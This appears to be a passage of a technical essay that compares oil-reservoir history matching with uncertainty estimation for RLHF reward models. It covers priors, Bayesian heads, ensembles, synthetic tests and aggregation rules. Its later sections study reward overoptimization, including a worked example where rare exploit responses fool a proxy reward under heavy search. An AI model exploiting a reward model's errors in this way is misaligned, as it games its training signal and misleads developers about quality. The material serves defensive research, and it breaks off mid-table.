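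The prior also affects which quantities the data inform. If the first zone had a prior variance of 2 and the second a variance of 1, measuring the sum would reduce the variance of the difference from 3 to 2.68, because a high sum would more likely come from the first zone. Geological priors rely heavily on this effect because they correlate neighbouring cells, so measurements at a well can provide information about rock that has almost no influence on the well's flow.

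### A reward that weighs correctness and length

Consider a reward model with two features. The feature c is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and l is 1 for a long answer and −1 for a short one. The score is

r = w_c · c + w_l · l

Suppose every comparison in the preference data pairs a long, correct answer with a short, wrong one, and annotators prefer the first 88% of the time. The two scores differ by 2(w_c + w_l), and under the Bradley–Terry model an 88% preference corresponds to a score difference of about 2, so w_c + w_l ≈ 1. The data don't determine w_c − w_l, because annotators who care only about correctness would make the same choices as annotators who care only about length.

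A long, wrong answer scores w_l − w_c, which depends only on the undetermined difference. Suppose two teams build ensembles. One draws the two weights independently, each with variance 1, so their sum and difference both have a variance of 2. The other draws weights that are nearly equal within each member (a correlation of 0.98). Their sum also has a variance of 2, but their difference has a variance of only 0.02. The table shows both ensembles after 1,000 comparisons.

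| | Wide prior | Narrow prior |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the comparisons | Same | Same |
| Variance of w_c + w_l | 0.0024 | 0.0024 |
| Variance of the score of a long, wrong answer | 2 | 0.02 |
| Predicted chance that people prefer a short, correct answer to a long, wrong one, for members one standard deviation either side of the average | 6% to 94% | 43% to 57% |

Held-out comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish the two ensembles either. The narrow one has a hundredth of the variance but contains no more information about what annotators value. If a developer subtracted one standard deviation from each score as a precaution, the long, wrong answer would lose 1.41 points with the wide ensemble and 0.14 with the narrow one.

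Comparisons of short, correct answers with long, wrong ones would help separate the effects of length and correctness, but a prior that is too narrow would slow the correction. Ten such comparisons would cut the wide ensemble's variance from 2 to about 0.1, but the narrow ensemble's only from 0.02 to 0.017. The narrow ensemble would need about 50 comparisons before the data counted as much as the prior.

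### Bayesian linear reward heads

Real reward models use far more features. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 for a version of LLaMA with 7 billion parameters. One of the methods compared in *RewardUQ*, the Bayesian linear head, keeps these features fixed and computes the uncertainty of the final layer directly, without an ensemble. The score is θᵀz, where z holds the features of a prompt and response. The prior gives each weight in θ a mean of zero and a variance of 1/λ. With Δz_i for the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one in comparison i, the most probable weights minimise

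−Σ log σ(θᵀΔz_i) + (λ/2) θᵀθ

The posterior has no simple exact formula, because the logistic function is not Gaussian. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature there. Differentiating the expression twice gives the curvature:

H = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) Δz_i Δz_iᵀ + λI

Here p_i is the predicted probability of the recorded choice and I is the identity matrix. The approximate covariance of the weights is H⁻¹, so the standard deviation of a score is

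u(z) = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

Now take a response whose features lie along a direction v that no comparison varies, so that Δz_iᵀv = 0 for every i. Multiplying H by v makes every term of the sum vanish, which leaves Hv = λv. Therefore H⁻¹v = v/λ, and

u(v) = ‖v‖/√λ

The result does not depend on the number of comparisons. For the long, wrong answer, v = (−1, 1) and ‖v‖² = 2, so the variance is 2 when λ = 1 and 0.02 when λ = 100. With 100,000 comparisons, changing λ from 1 to 100 would shift the fitted sum of the weights by only about 0.1%, so the accuracy of the fit, even on held-out comparisons of the same kind, is almost no help in choosing λ.

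Few directions in real data are completely unseen. If the comparisons supply information h along a direction, the variance there is 1/(h + λ), so the prior's influence shrinks gradually as h grows.

Like earlier work, *RewardUQ* leaves out the factor p_i(1 − p_i), so H takes little compute to update when new labels arrive. That factor is never larger than a quarter, so leaving it out gives each comparison at least four times its proper weight. This cuts the standard deviation to half its proper size or less in directions with plenty of data, but doesn't change it in unseen directions. *RewardUQ* also multiplies u by a common factor to obtain upper and lower bounds. A factor of two would at best correct the uncertainty in the well-measured directions, and it would double the uncertainty in the unseen ones.

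### Centring the scores

Each member may add an arbitrary constant to its scores for a prompt, so a developer has to remove that constant before comparing members. Suppose one member scores two responses 3 and 1, and another scores them −4 and −6. Both give the first response an 88% probability of being preferred, yet each response's score has a standard deviation of 4.95 across the two members. Subtracting each member's average for the prompt gives 1 and −1 in both cases, which reduces the standard deviation to zero. *RewardUQ* says that developers often overlook this step, and that leaving the constants in can produce large but meaningless standard deviations.

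Linear heads need centring too. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The shared feature cancels in the comparison, so its weight stays unknown. With 1,000 comparisons, λ = 0.01 and the simplified H, the raw score of the (1, 1) response has a variance of about 100. Subtracting the other response's features as a reference leaves (0, 1), whose score has a variance of 0.001. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

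Centring doesn't remove the uncertainty that matters. In the example with correctness and length, the features of the four possible kinds of answer average to zero, so the long, wrong answer keeps its variance of 2.

### What unlimited preferences cannot determine

The prior can still matter however many comparisons are collected. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what remains unknown even with infinite data. In its setting, an agent moves through a series of states and collects a reward at each step. An annotator compares whole trajectories, and the Bradley–Terry formula applies to their total rewards, with later steps discounted by a factor γ.

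They prove that such comparisons determine the reward except for two kinds of change. One, called potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function that has the same value at all starting states. These terms cancel along a trajectory, except for the starting value, so every trajectory's total shifts by the same constant. The other kind assigns arbitrary rewards to steps that no trajectory can reach.

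When a language model gives one response to one prompt, potential shaping reduces to the constant that centring removes, which is harmless because it cannot change which response is best. The unreachable steps are the serious problem. In a preference dataset, they correspond to responses unlike any that annotators saw. For example, if every pair compares a long, correct answer with a short, wrong one, adding more such pairs will not determine the score of a long, wrong answer.

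Skalse and colleagues find that noisy annotators reveal more about the reward than perfect ones. A perfect annotator picks the better answer every time, whether it leads by 0.1 points or by 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a noisy annotator picks it 52% of the time when it leads by 0.1 and 95% of the time when it leads by 3, so the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of the gap. This works only if real mistakes follow the model.

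Ambiguity about the reward function doesn't matter if every function that fits the data leads to the same decision. Skalse and colleagues show that this holds for most kinds of data when the goal is to find the best behaviour in the same environment. They also note that there is no such guarantee in an environment with very different reachable states. There the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, which is its built-in tendency to favour some solutions over others, or its prior in Bayesian terms. Training a language model against a reward model carries a similar risk, because the language model produces responses that the comparisons did not cover.

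Low training error does not guarantee low regret either, as Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). Regret is the true reward lost by following the learned reward instead of the true one. Zhu and colleagues give a case with four possible responses in which always choosing the highest-scoring one leads to an average regret of at least 0.1 points, however many comparisons there are. They also prove a general theorem that the fitted weights converge on the true ones in the directions the data cover.

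In a simpler example, annotators compare responses A and B a thousand times and find A better, but compare C with A only once. C is truly one point worse than A, so it has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the fit gives C the highest score that the limits on the weights allow, and the system returns C. The expected loss is 0.27 points, and another million comparisons of A and B would not reduce it.

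To avoid this, Zhu and colleagues choose the response with the best score under the least favourable weights that the data still permit. For a linear reward, this means subtracting a multiple of

√((z − z₀)ᵀ (Σ_D + λI)⁻¹ (z − z₀))

where z₀ is the reference and Σ_D is the average of Δz_i Δz_iᵀ. Apart from scaling, this is the uncertainty of the Bayesian head. In the case with four responses, the regret then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons. However, their confidence set assumes that the true weight vector has a length of at most B. Along an unseen direction, the subtracted amount never falls below a fixed multiple of B‖z − z₀‖. The method avoids an explicit prior, but an assumption made before seeing the data still sets the uncertainty there.

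Other proofs exclude unseen directions by assumption. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) assumes that the comparisons vary every feature direction and that the data cover whatever responses the trained model might favour. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) requires coverage only of the behaviour that the developer hopes to reach. It warns that preferences about poorly covered responses can be badly estimated and mislead training. A developer can compute which directions the comparisons vary, but can't fully check whether the data cover responses that training has yet to produce.

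### Evidence behind a geological prior

Geologists have independent evidence about the rock between the wells. *Hybrid iterative ensemble smoother for history matching of hierarchical models* mentions modern landscapes that resemble the one in which the rock formed, in addition to measurements from the field itself. A geologist can use the widths of a present-day river's channels as a guide to the widths of buried ones.

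Such priors are still often wrong. The same paper reports that in many field applications the prior was too narrow and often conflicted with past measurements, which leads to biased forecasts and unjustified certainty. In one of its synthetic tests, permeability was correlated over a longer distance in one direction than in the other. The average squared mismatch with the data was 365 with the correct prior and 2,142 when the prior had the long direction wrong by 90 degrees. When the direction was treated as unknown, an algorithm designed for that purpose reduced the mismatch to 1,151, but a standard ensemble smoother did much worse, at 13,000.

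The poor match revealed the mistake in that test because the direction of the correlation affects how fluid reaches the wells. Engineers can use such mismatches to choose among rival geological scenarios. *3D latent diffusion models for parameterizing and history matching multiscenario facies systems* (2025) varied the share of mud and the direction and width of the channels across 200 models. On synthetic reservoirs, history matching narrowed these scenario parameters along with the rest of the model. If a prior is wrong only in ways that don't affect the data, the match won't reveal the error, which is why the outside evidence matters.

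### The accidental prior of a reward model ensemble

The simplest reward model ensembles consist of several networks trained with different random seeds, sometimes on resampled comparisons. To save computation, the members of many ensembles share one pretrained language model, and each has its own small head. The seed determines the head's initial weights and usually the order of the training data.

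For a linear head, the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss is a weighted sum of the differences Δz_i, so ordinary gradient descent never moves the weights along an unseen direction. The members' final disagreement there is the disagreement they started with. If a developer starts every head at zero, all members will agree perfectly about the long, wrong answer. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, reduces spread even when the initial weights differ. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, 10,000 steps would cut a variance of 2 along an unseen direction to 0.27, even though the data contain no evidence about that direction.

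The head ensemble in *RewardUQ* counteracts this with a penalty on each member's distance from its own initial weights. Randomized maximum likelihood uses nearly the same term to keep a reservoir model close to its prior draw, though it also adds noise to the data. The prior draw describes plausible geology, but developers usually choose the scale of random initial weights to make training stable, and the resulting heads do not represent plausible sets of human values.

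*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposes supplying the missing prior by adding the output of a fixed random network to each member, so that members keep differing where they have no data. It leaves open what kinds of random function are appropriate. Weng (2023), in *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also objects that ordinary ensembles lack an explicit prior, and designs the fixed networks to differ from one another as much as possible at the start. This guards against false agreement, but the largest possible spread is no better justified than a small one.

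*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses a prior designed to suppress shortcuts such as length and style. It builds each score from non-negative factors, with gamma priors that favour solutions with few active factors. A gamma distribution has a shape parameter α, and small values of α concentrate most of the probability near zero. If w_c and w_l had such priors and had to add up to 1, their difference would have a variance of 1/(2α + 1). With α = 0.1 the variance would be 0.83, and the members would mostly split into those that reward correctness and those that reward length, which fairly represents what the comparisons leave open. With α = 10 it would be 0.05, and the members would mostly agree on an even mix. Even a carefully motivated prior therefore has a setting that cannot be checked against the comparisons.

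### Does pretraining supply the missing prior?

A defender of reward model ensembles could answer that pretraining is itself an informative prior. The language model was trained on a huge amount of human writing, including many judgments about good and bad answers, so its features and starting weights are not arbitrary. In the toy example, pretraining might well make the average of w_c − w_l positive, because people generally write as if correctness matters more than length.

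*RewardUQ* found that model size and initialization had the largest effects on its results. Methods that keep the language model's features fixed did much better starting from a model already tuned on about 26 million preference pairs than from a general-purpose one.

A reward model also inherits particular values from its starting model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token (a word or piece of a word) in each model's vocabulary as the answer. On 27 positively worded prompts, the Llama-based models ranked words about agency, such as freedom and success, higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about communion, such as love and friendship,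 lower. The pattern reversed on 27 negatively worded prompts, such as those asking for "the worst thing ever", which points to the same preferences. The original language models showed the same pattern before any reward training.

Those ten models came from different developers, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own pairs with identical data and settings. When they used about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed for about the first third of training and then stabilised. With a different dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove the gap, and models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others at that point. One-word answers are a narrow test, and a difference between two models cannot be used to tell which is closer to human preferences. But this pattern would be expected if the comparisons only partly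 overrode a prior inherited from pretraining.

These results support the defender's reply about the centre of the prior but not about its width, which is what an ensemble needs. Members built on one pretrained model share its starting point, and random seeds scatter them around that point by an amount unrelated to the model's pretraining text. Ten Llama-based members could agree closely on the rank of "freedom" while a Gemma-based member, trained on the same comparisons, disagreed with all of them. If the average of w_c − w_l varied between base models with a variance of 1, and seeds added 0.02, an ensemble built on one base model would have a variance of 0.02, compared with 1.02 for an ensemble drawn from many.

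Using several base models would therefore give a better estimate of the width, but it would still miss any error they all share. A developer could also estimate the width by assuming that the unseen weights have a similar range to the fitted weights in the well-measured directions. Geologists similarly use the variability of rock at the wells to estimate how much the rock between them varies, and they can test the estimate by drilling a new well. For a reward model, the equivalent test is a small set of comparisons chosen to separate features that usually occur together, such as short, correct answers against long, wrong ones.

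## Oil reservoir tests where the true answer is known

Nobody can see the rock between real wells, so researchers test history matching on synthetic fields. They choose a set of rock properties as the truth, simulate the field's production and usually add random measurement errors. They hide the true properties, fit models to data from the early years and compare the forecasts with the later years of the same simulation.

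The obvious check is whether the forecast interval contains the true value. A single field provides weak evidence, because a calibrated 80% interval misses the true value one time in five, while an overconfident method's 80% interval might still contain it half the time. Over ten separate fields, the calibrated method's intervals would contain the true value eight times on average. The overconfident method would have only about a 5% chance of reaching eight or more.

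A stricter check compares the ensemble with the exact posterior, which a very long MCMC run can provide. Iglesias, Law and Stuart (2012), in *Evaluation of Gaussian approximations for data assimilation in reservoir models*, argue for this check because comparing the ensemble with the true answer mixes up the algorithm's accuracy with how informative the data are.

Both checks usually use the same simulator to generate the data and to fit them, with a prior that contains the truth. Iglesias and colleagues drew their first true reservoir from the prior. Failure under these ideal conditions is therefore strong evidence against a method, but success does not mean the method will work on a real field. Real simulators are inexact, and JPT's *Bayesian-Style History Matching* (2016) warns that fitting an inexact one to large amounts of data can make forecasts overconfident. In the SPE feature, Emerick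 attributed many bad forecasts to wrong assumptions and misinterpretations, which a synthetic test normally leaves out.

### The Imperial College fault model

The best-known cautionary example is a vertical slice through a reservoir, with only three unknowns. Its six layers alternate between good sand, which lets fluid through easily, and poor sand, which does not. Water enters through a well on the left and oil leaves through a well on the right. Halfway between the wells, a fault has shifted the layers on one side up or down relative to the other.

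| Unknown | Range searched | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Throw of the fault (the vertical distance of the shift) | 0 to 60 feet | 10.4 feet |
| Permeability of the good sand | 100 to 200 millidarcies | 131.6 millidarcies |
| Permeability of the poor sand | 0 to 50 millidarcies | 1.3 millidarcies |

*An analysis of history matching errors* (Tavassoli, Carter and King, 2005) varied one of the three unknowns at a time. The same group also simulated about 160,000 random combinations of all three. *Our calibrated model has poor predictive value* (Carter, Ballester and colleagues, 2006) used the model to challenge the common assumption that a model fitted to measurements will have at least some ability to predict. The best match among the 160,000 predicted later production very poorly, even though neither the data nor the simulator contained errors.

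*Characterising the parameter space of a highly nonlinear inverse problem* (2006) investigated what went wrong. The history was three years of monthly oil, water and injection rates, and the forecast covered the next seven years. None of the random models had landed in the basin around the truth, the region from which steadily improving the match leads to the true values. If 160,000 random draws all miss a region, it probably occupies less than about one part in 50,000 of the search space. A genetic algorithm, which produces new candidates from earlier ones, found the basin within 7,050 simulations, or about 60 hours of computing.

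The algorithm also found regions of good matches far from the truth. After a finer search of each region, the lowest misfit was 0.0017 near the truth, 0.0925 for throws between 31 and 39 feet, and 0.2729 for throws between 3.5 and 6.5 feet. In all three cases, the typical error was smaller than the 6% measurement error the study assumed when weighting the data. An engineer who had found only one of the false regions would have no reason to keep looking, but the models there could not reproduce the later production. The false region with large throws was the biggest, which made it the easiest to find.

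The fault's geometry explains why such different models match. As the throw grows, a layer of good sand slides past poor sand and then meets another layer of good sand. The connection between the two sides weakens and then recovers, so a small throw and a large one can let through similar amounts of fluid. Josset, Demyanov and colleagues (2015), in *Accelerating Monte Carlo Markov chains with proxy and error models*, attribute the narrow regions of good matches, separated by very poor matches, to these fluctuations.

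With perfect data, the truth was apparently the only exact match, so better measurements and a more thorough search would eventually lead to it. In the two-zone reservoir of the earlier sections, however, no measurement of the sum could determine the difference.

### Water breakthrough and the quality of the forecast

The three-year record from the fault model contains little information about water. The producing well yielded no water for the first 29 months, so only seven of the 36 monthly readings could record any. Before water arrives, the rates mainly reflect the total resistance to flow between the two wells. The forecast also depends on how the water divides among the layers, which the early rates barely reveal. When *Characterising the parameter space of a highly nonlinear inverse problem* extended the history to five years, the false regions became fewer and less prominent.

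Tabassum Tinni's 2020 doctoral thesis at Imperial College, *Forecasting errors from history matched reservoir models*, examined this effect more systematically. It started with the fault model and then moved to two-dimensional reservoirs with random permeability. In each comparison, one reservoir served as the truth and another as the fitted model. Forecasts were generally good if water had broken through in both reservoirs before the history ended. The quality of the match was related to the ratio of their breakthrough times, in a way that depended on how much the permeability varied.

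Good matches did not always produce good forecasts, and a moderately bad match sometimes did, depending on how far ahead the forecast reached. A three-dimensional model with five layers showed the same general pattern, although the numbers might be specific to each case. An engineer can learn more from one month of production data after breakthrough than from a year of data before it, so the length of a production record does not reliably indicate how useful it is.

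### How the search affects the spread

Erbaş and Christie (2007) also used the fault model, in *How Does Sampling Strategy Affect Uncertainty Estimations?*, to test how much the reported uncertainty depends on the search algorithm. They ran three searches with the same prior and data. One used a genetic algorithm. The other two used a neighbourhood algorithm, which repeatedly generates new models close to the best ones so far, and differed in how widely they explored. Erbaş and Christie then weighted the models from each search by their fit to the history and calculated an 80% interval for total oil recovery after ten years. They used a database of uniformly spread models as the reference.

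| Search | Models simulated | Lowest misfit | Width of the 80% interval, thousand barrels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform database | 159,661 | Not listed | 49.7 |
| Genetic algorithm | 3,522 | 0.95 | 36.1 |
| Neighbourhood algorithm, narrower search | 1,700 | 0.29 | 6.5 |
| Neighbourhood algorithm, wider search | 3,400 | 0.09 | 36.8 |

The narrower neighbourhood search matched the history better than the genetic algorithm but produced an interval less than a fifth as wide. It found four clusters of good matches, none of them near the truth, and the best-fitting models all gave similar forecasts. Erbaş and Christie stopped the search when the match no longer improved, as an engineer probably would. An engineer could not have told from the low misfit that the ensemble was overconfident.

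The two intermediate intervals contained the true recovery, but the widest one, from the database, lay entirely above it. An 80% interval should miss the truth one time in five, so a single hit or miss is little evidence about a method, and this miss does not make the database the worst of the four.

Erbaş and Christie's intervals are probably wider than the usual likelihood would have given, because they averaged the squared errors over the data instead of adding them up. The whole production record therefore counted for about as much as one or two measurements. Their threshold for a good forecast was also fairly loose, so models with almost any throw could meet it if both permeabilities were close to their true values.

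Even with only three unknowns, the interval was still changing after Erbaş and Christie extended the genetic search to 12,550 models. The interval depended less on the number of simulations than on whether the search found "diverging models", which match the history but depart from the truth later. The database contained the most diverging models and gave the widest interval. These models were most common when the history ended before water breakthrough, less common when it ended at breakthrough, and least common when it ended after.

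Erbaş and Christie suggest searching for models that minimise the misfit to the history while maximising the differences between their forecasts. A developer could likewise train reward models to fit the comparisons equally well but score new responses as differently as possible. Such an ensemble would show the range of scores that the data allow, though this range would still depend on the limits the developer placed on the weights. It would not give probabilities, because its members are chosen to be extreme.

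### PUNQ-S3

The same researchers ran several algorithms on the fault model, whereas in the PUNQ project separate teams estimated the uncertainty for the same hidden field. The project involved ten European universities, research institutes and oil companies. One participant created a synthetic reservoir, PUNQ-S3, and simulated eight years of production from it. The other teams received the production data with noise added, along with some other information about the field. They had to forecast the total recovery after 16.5 years and state how uncertain the forecast was. Silva and colleagues later used PUNQ-S3 to measure ensemble collapse.

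The teams used different techniques, and Floris, Bush and colleagues published the first comparison in *Methods for quantifying the uncertainty of production forecasts* (2001). According to a later paper, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Production Forecasts* (2001), the teams "came up with a wide range of answers". That paper gave a somewhat different interpretation of the results and added three more methods. The first was importance sampling, which draws models from the prior and weights each by how well it matches the data. The second matched several models by adjusting the rock properties at selected points, and the third was MCMC.

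The project defined uncertainty as a Bayesian posterior and assumed independent, normally distributed measurement errors. Once the prior and the error sizes are fixed, only one posterior is correct. If the teams' answers differed widely, either some methods sampled the posterior badly or the teams had turned the same geological information into different priors. Comparing the answers with the true recovery can't show which explanation is right, because several very different intervals can contain the same number.

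A long enough MCMC run could have distinguished between the two explanations by computing the correct posterior for one agreed prior, but Iglesias and colleagues report that the chain on PUNQ-S3 was too short to be conclusive. Two later studies compared the ensemble Kalman filter with RML on this field, but also judged them by whether their intervals contained the true value.

### Comparisons with long Markov chains

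Iglesias and colleagues ran Markov chains long enough for them to closely agree, on three reservoirs simple enough to simulate millions of times. In the first reservoir, only oil flowed, towards nine wells. In the other two, water pushed the oil through the rock, with five wells in one and 25 in the other. The unknown was the logarithm of permeability at every point. For each reservoir, they ran 110 chains of 500,000 steps from different draws of the prior, which took 55 million simulations.

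They then compared the mean and variance of this posterior with the results of methods that need much less computation. Linearisation finds the most probable model and places a Gaussian around it, as the Laplace approximation does for a reward head. The square-root filter is a version of the ensemble Kalman filter that adjusts the members' deviations from their average directly, without adding noise to the data.

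Each cell in the table gives the error in the mean, then the error in the variance. The error in the mean is relative to how far the data moved the mean from the prior, so a method that ignored the data would have an error of 100%. The error in the variance is relative to the exact variance.

| Method | Oil only, 9 wells | Oil and water, 5 wells | Oil and water, 25 wells | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
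| Linearisation | 3%, 9% | 28%, 14% | 13%, 17% | 25 to 350 |
| RML, 50 members | 15%, 26% | 25%, 48% | 17%, 31% | 1,250 to 18,500 |
| Kalman filter, 50 members | 64%, 42% | 116%, 42% | 93%, 82% | 50 |
| Kalman filter with localization, 50 members | 55%, 29% | 60%, 26% | 64%, 62% | 50 |
| Square-root filter with localization, 50 members | 45%, 21% | 48%, 26% | 54%, 47% | 50 |
| Kalman filter, 5,000 to 18,500 members | 10%, 9% | 34%, 22% | 11%, 15% | 5,000 to 18,500 |

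In the five-well reservoir, the basic Kalman filter with 50 members estimated the mean less accurately than a method that ignored the data. Localization roughly halved that error without extra simulations. Among the methods with 50 members, RML always had the most accurate mean, but in the five-well case it greatly overestimated the variance. Iglesias and colleagues suggest that some members ended up with extreme permeabilities in areas that barely affect production, where the penalty for moving away from the prior draw may have been too weak to prevent this.

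Large ensembles removed most of the chance correlations but did not converge on the correct posterior. In the nine-well reservoir, the error in the variance was 7.5% with 1,250 members and 9.4% with 5,000. In the 25-well reservoir, it rose from 10% with 1,000 members to 15% with 18,500. The remaining error comes from the filter's linear approximation, so adding members cannot remove it. An ensemble of reward models updated this way would have the same problem if its scores depended nonlinearly on the weights.

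The study also tested forecasts under new conditions by adding four wells after 50 days of production from the original nine, then simulating another 100 days. The exact posterior gave narrow forecasts at the old wells and wide ones at the new wells. At one new well, the data barely changed the forecast. The Kalman filter without localization gave too narrow a forecast there, a sign of ensemble collapse. RML came closest to the correct distribution of forecasts in this test.

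In the five-well reservoir, linearisation gave a reasonable mean and variance for the permeability, but it and all the other approximations described the distribution of future oil production poorly. By analogy, a developer who checks only the uncertainty of a reward model's weights could misjudge the uncertainty of its scores, particularly for the responses that training makes more likely.

This study did not test ES-MDA, but Emerick compared it with seven other ensemble methods on the small reservoir with the long reference chain. ES-MDA performed best overall, and its estimate of uncertainty was comparable to that of RML with adjoint gradients. This is encouraging because engineers now commonly use ES-MDA, but Emerick also developed the method, and the comparison used a single test problem.

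Emerick also combined the Kalman filter with MCMC to repair members that matched the data poorly. Such members come from regions of low posterior probability, so they should be rare in a correct sample. The filter supplies a starting ensemble, and the Markov chain then moves towards more probable models. The combined method is slower than the filter alone, but it matches the data better and describes the uncertainty more accurately.

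### Posteriors with several peaks

Linearisation was arguably the best method for mean and variance combined in the study by Iglesias and colleagues, but all of their posteriors had a single peak. The fault model's posterior has several peaks, so a single Gaussian would be badly misleading there.

As a simplified example, suppose throws of 10 and 37 feet are equally probable and everything in between is ruled out. The mean throw, 23.5 feet, matches the data badly, and the standard deviation is 13.5 feet. A Gaussian ensemble with the same mean and standard deviation would have only about a fifth of its members within three feet of either peak. Matching the mean and variance perfectly is therefore little evidence that an ensemble contains usable models.

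An ordinary Markov chain also works poorly, because it rarely crosses the improbable region between peaks. Population MCMC runs several chains in parallel, each with the likelihood raised to a different power between zero and one. Chains with low powers give the data less weight and cross easily, and the chains occasionally swap positions. Josset and colleagues list a population MCMC study of the fault model that needed 45,000 simulations, compared with 2,050 for one optimisation method and about 700 for a search guided by a machine-learning classifier. If each simulation takes 30 seconds, 45,000 take about 16 days on one machine.

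RML can place members at separate peaks, as in the earlier example with m² = 1, but the share of members at each peak may not match that peak's posterior probability. If members start from prior draws and move to nearby matches, more of them will end up at a peak with a wide basin, even if that peak doesn't contain more of the probability.

Reward models can face this difficulty too, depending on the prior and how much of the network is trained. With fixed features and a Gaussian prior, the Bradley–Terry posterior has exactly one peak, because both the loss and the prior's penalty are convex functions of the weights. Linearisation is then reasonable, at least in directions where the comparisons are informative. A prior that favours sparse solutions, like the gamma priors described earlier, can create several peaks even with fixed features. Training the whole network also removes the guarantee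 of a single peak, and ensemble members that start from the same pretrained weights may all end up near the same peak.

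## Reward model tests where the true answer is known

To tell whether training with a reward model has actually improved a language model's responses, researchers need to know the responses' true quality, and collecting enough human judgments at every stage of training is expensive. Petroleum researchers avoid a similar problem by inventing a synthetic field. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did much the same for reward models. They took an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the true quality of every response. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of those labels. They then searched for responses that a proxy scored highly and checked their gold scores.

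The gold model corresponds to the hidden reservoir, its labels to the production record, and the gold scores after the search to the later years of production. The reward test is harder than most synthetic oil tests in one respect. Those tests usually fit the same simulator that generated the data, so an ensemble member can in principle be exactly right. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, so even their best weights might not reproduce the gold scores. The test is also easier than learning from real human preferences. All the models came from the GPT-3 family, so the proxies and the gold model may share tendencies that people do not have, and the gold model's preferences are consistent, while human annotators disagree.

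### Overoptimization

The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This is overoptimization, in which training a system against a reward model keeps raising the score even as true quality stalls or falls.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of search by the KL divergence between the original language model and the optimised one. For best-of-n selection it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score followed

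best-of-n selection: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of preference data. Under best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), and the whole gain is gone by d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using runs up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it at n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty worked much like stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

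Ordinary random error cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed. If a response scores s points above average, its true quality is on average

s · Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

above average. With equal variances, the response is half as good as its score suggests, but a higher score still means a better response. More search would always help. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors have a different distribution or some other mechanism is at work.

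Rare, large errors are enough to cause the fall. Suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution and the proxy scores every response correctly except for one in 1,000. These exceptions are exploits, each with a true quality of −3 and a proxy score of 6. The system returns the response with the highest proxy score.

| Responses searched | Chance that they include an exploit | Average true quality of the returned response |
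|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.7 |
| 12,500 | Nearly 100% | −3.0 |

The proxy is right 99.9% of the time in all four rows.

### Rules for combining the members

An ensemble gives each response several scores, but the search needs a single reward. The formula that produces it is the aggregation rule. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. For k members with scores r₁ to r_k, they are

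mean: r̄ = (1/k) Σ r_i

minimum: the lowest r_i

variance penalty: r̄ − λ · (1/k) Σ (r_i − r̄)²

where λ sets how much disagreement costs. Suppose four of five members give the exploit 6 points and the fifth correctly gives it −3. The mean is 4.2, which still beats the best ordinary response in a typical set of 12,500 (about 3.9). The minimum is −3, and the variance penalty with λ = 0.5 gives −2.3, so both of these rules reject the exploit. If all five members give it 6 points, all three rules accept it.

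Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that a single formula contains all three rules, with the variance penalty as an approximation. They imagine an adversary who may change how much weight each member gets in order to make the response look as bad as possible. The members start with equal weights p_i = 1/k, and the adversary chooses new weights q_i that minimise

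Σ q_i r_i + β Σ q_i log(q_i/p_i)

The second sum is the KL divergence between the new and old weights, so β is the price of changing them. Setting the derivative for each q_i to zero, with the weights adding up to one, gives

q_i = p_i exp(−r_i/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p_i exp(−r_i/β)

The adversary therefore moves weight towards the members with the lowest scores. Substituting these weights gives log(q_i/p_i) = −r_i/β − log Z. The terms with r_i then cancel, and the minimum is

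r_robust = −β log Z = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where E is the average over members. When β is very large, changing the weights costs too much and the result is the mean. When β is close to zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score and the result is the minimum. In between, the formula expands into

r̄ − variance/(2β) + further terms

If the scores have a normal distribution, the further terms are zero and the formula is exactly a variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

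Hahami and colleagues illustrate the difference with ten ensemble members that score a suspicious response differently. In the version below, eight give it 2 and two give it −1.

| β | Exact formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
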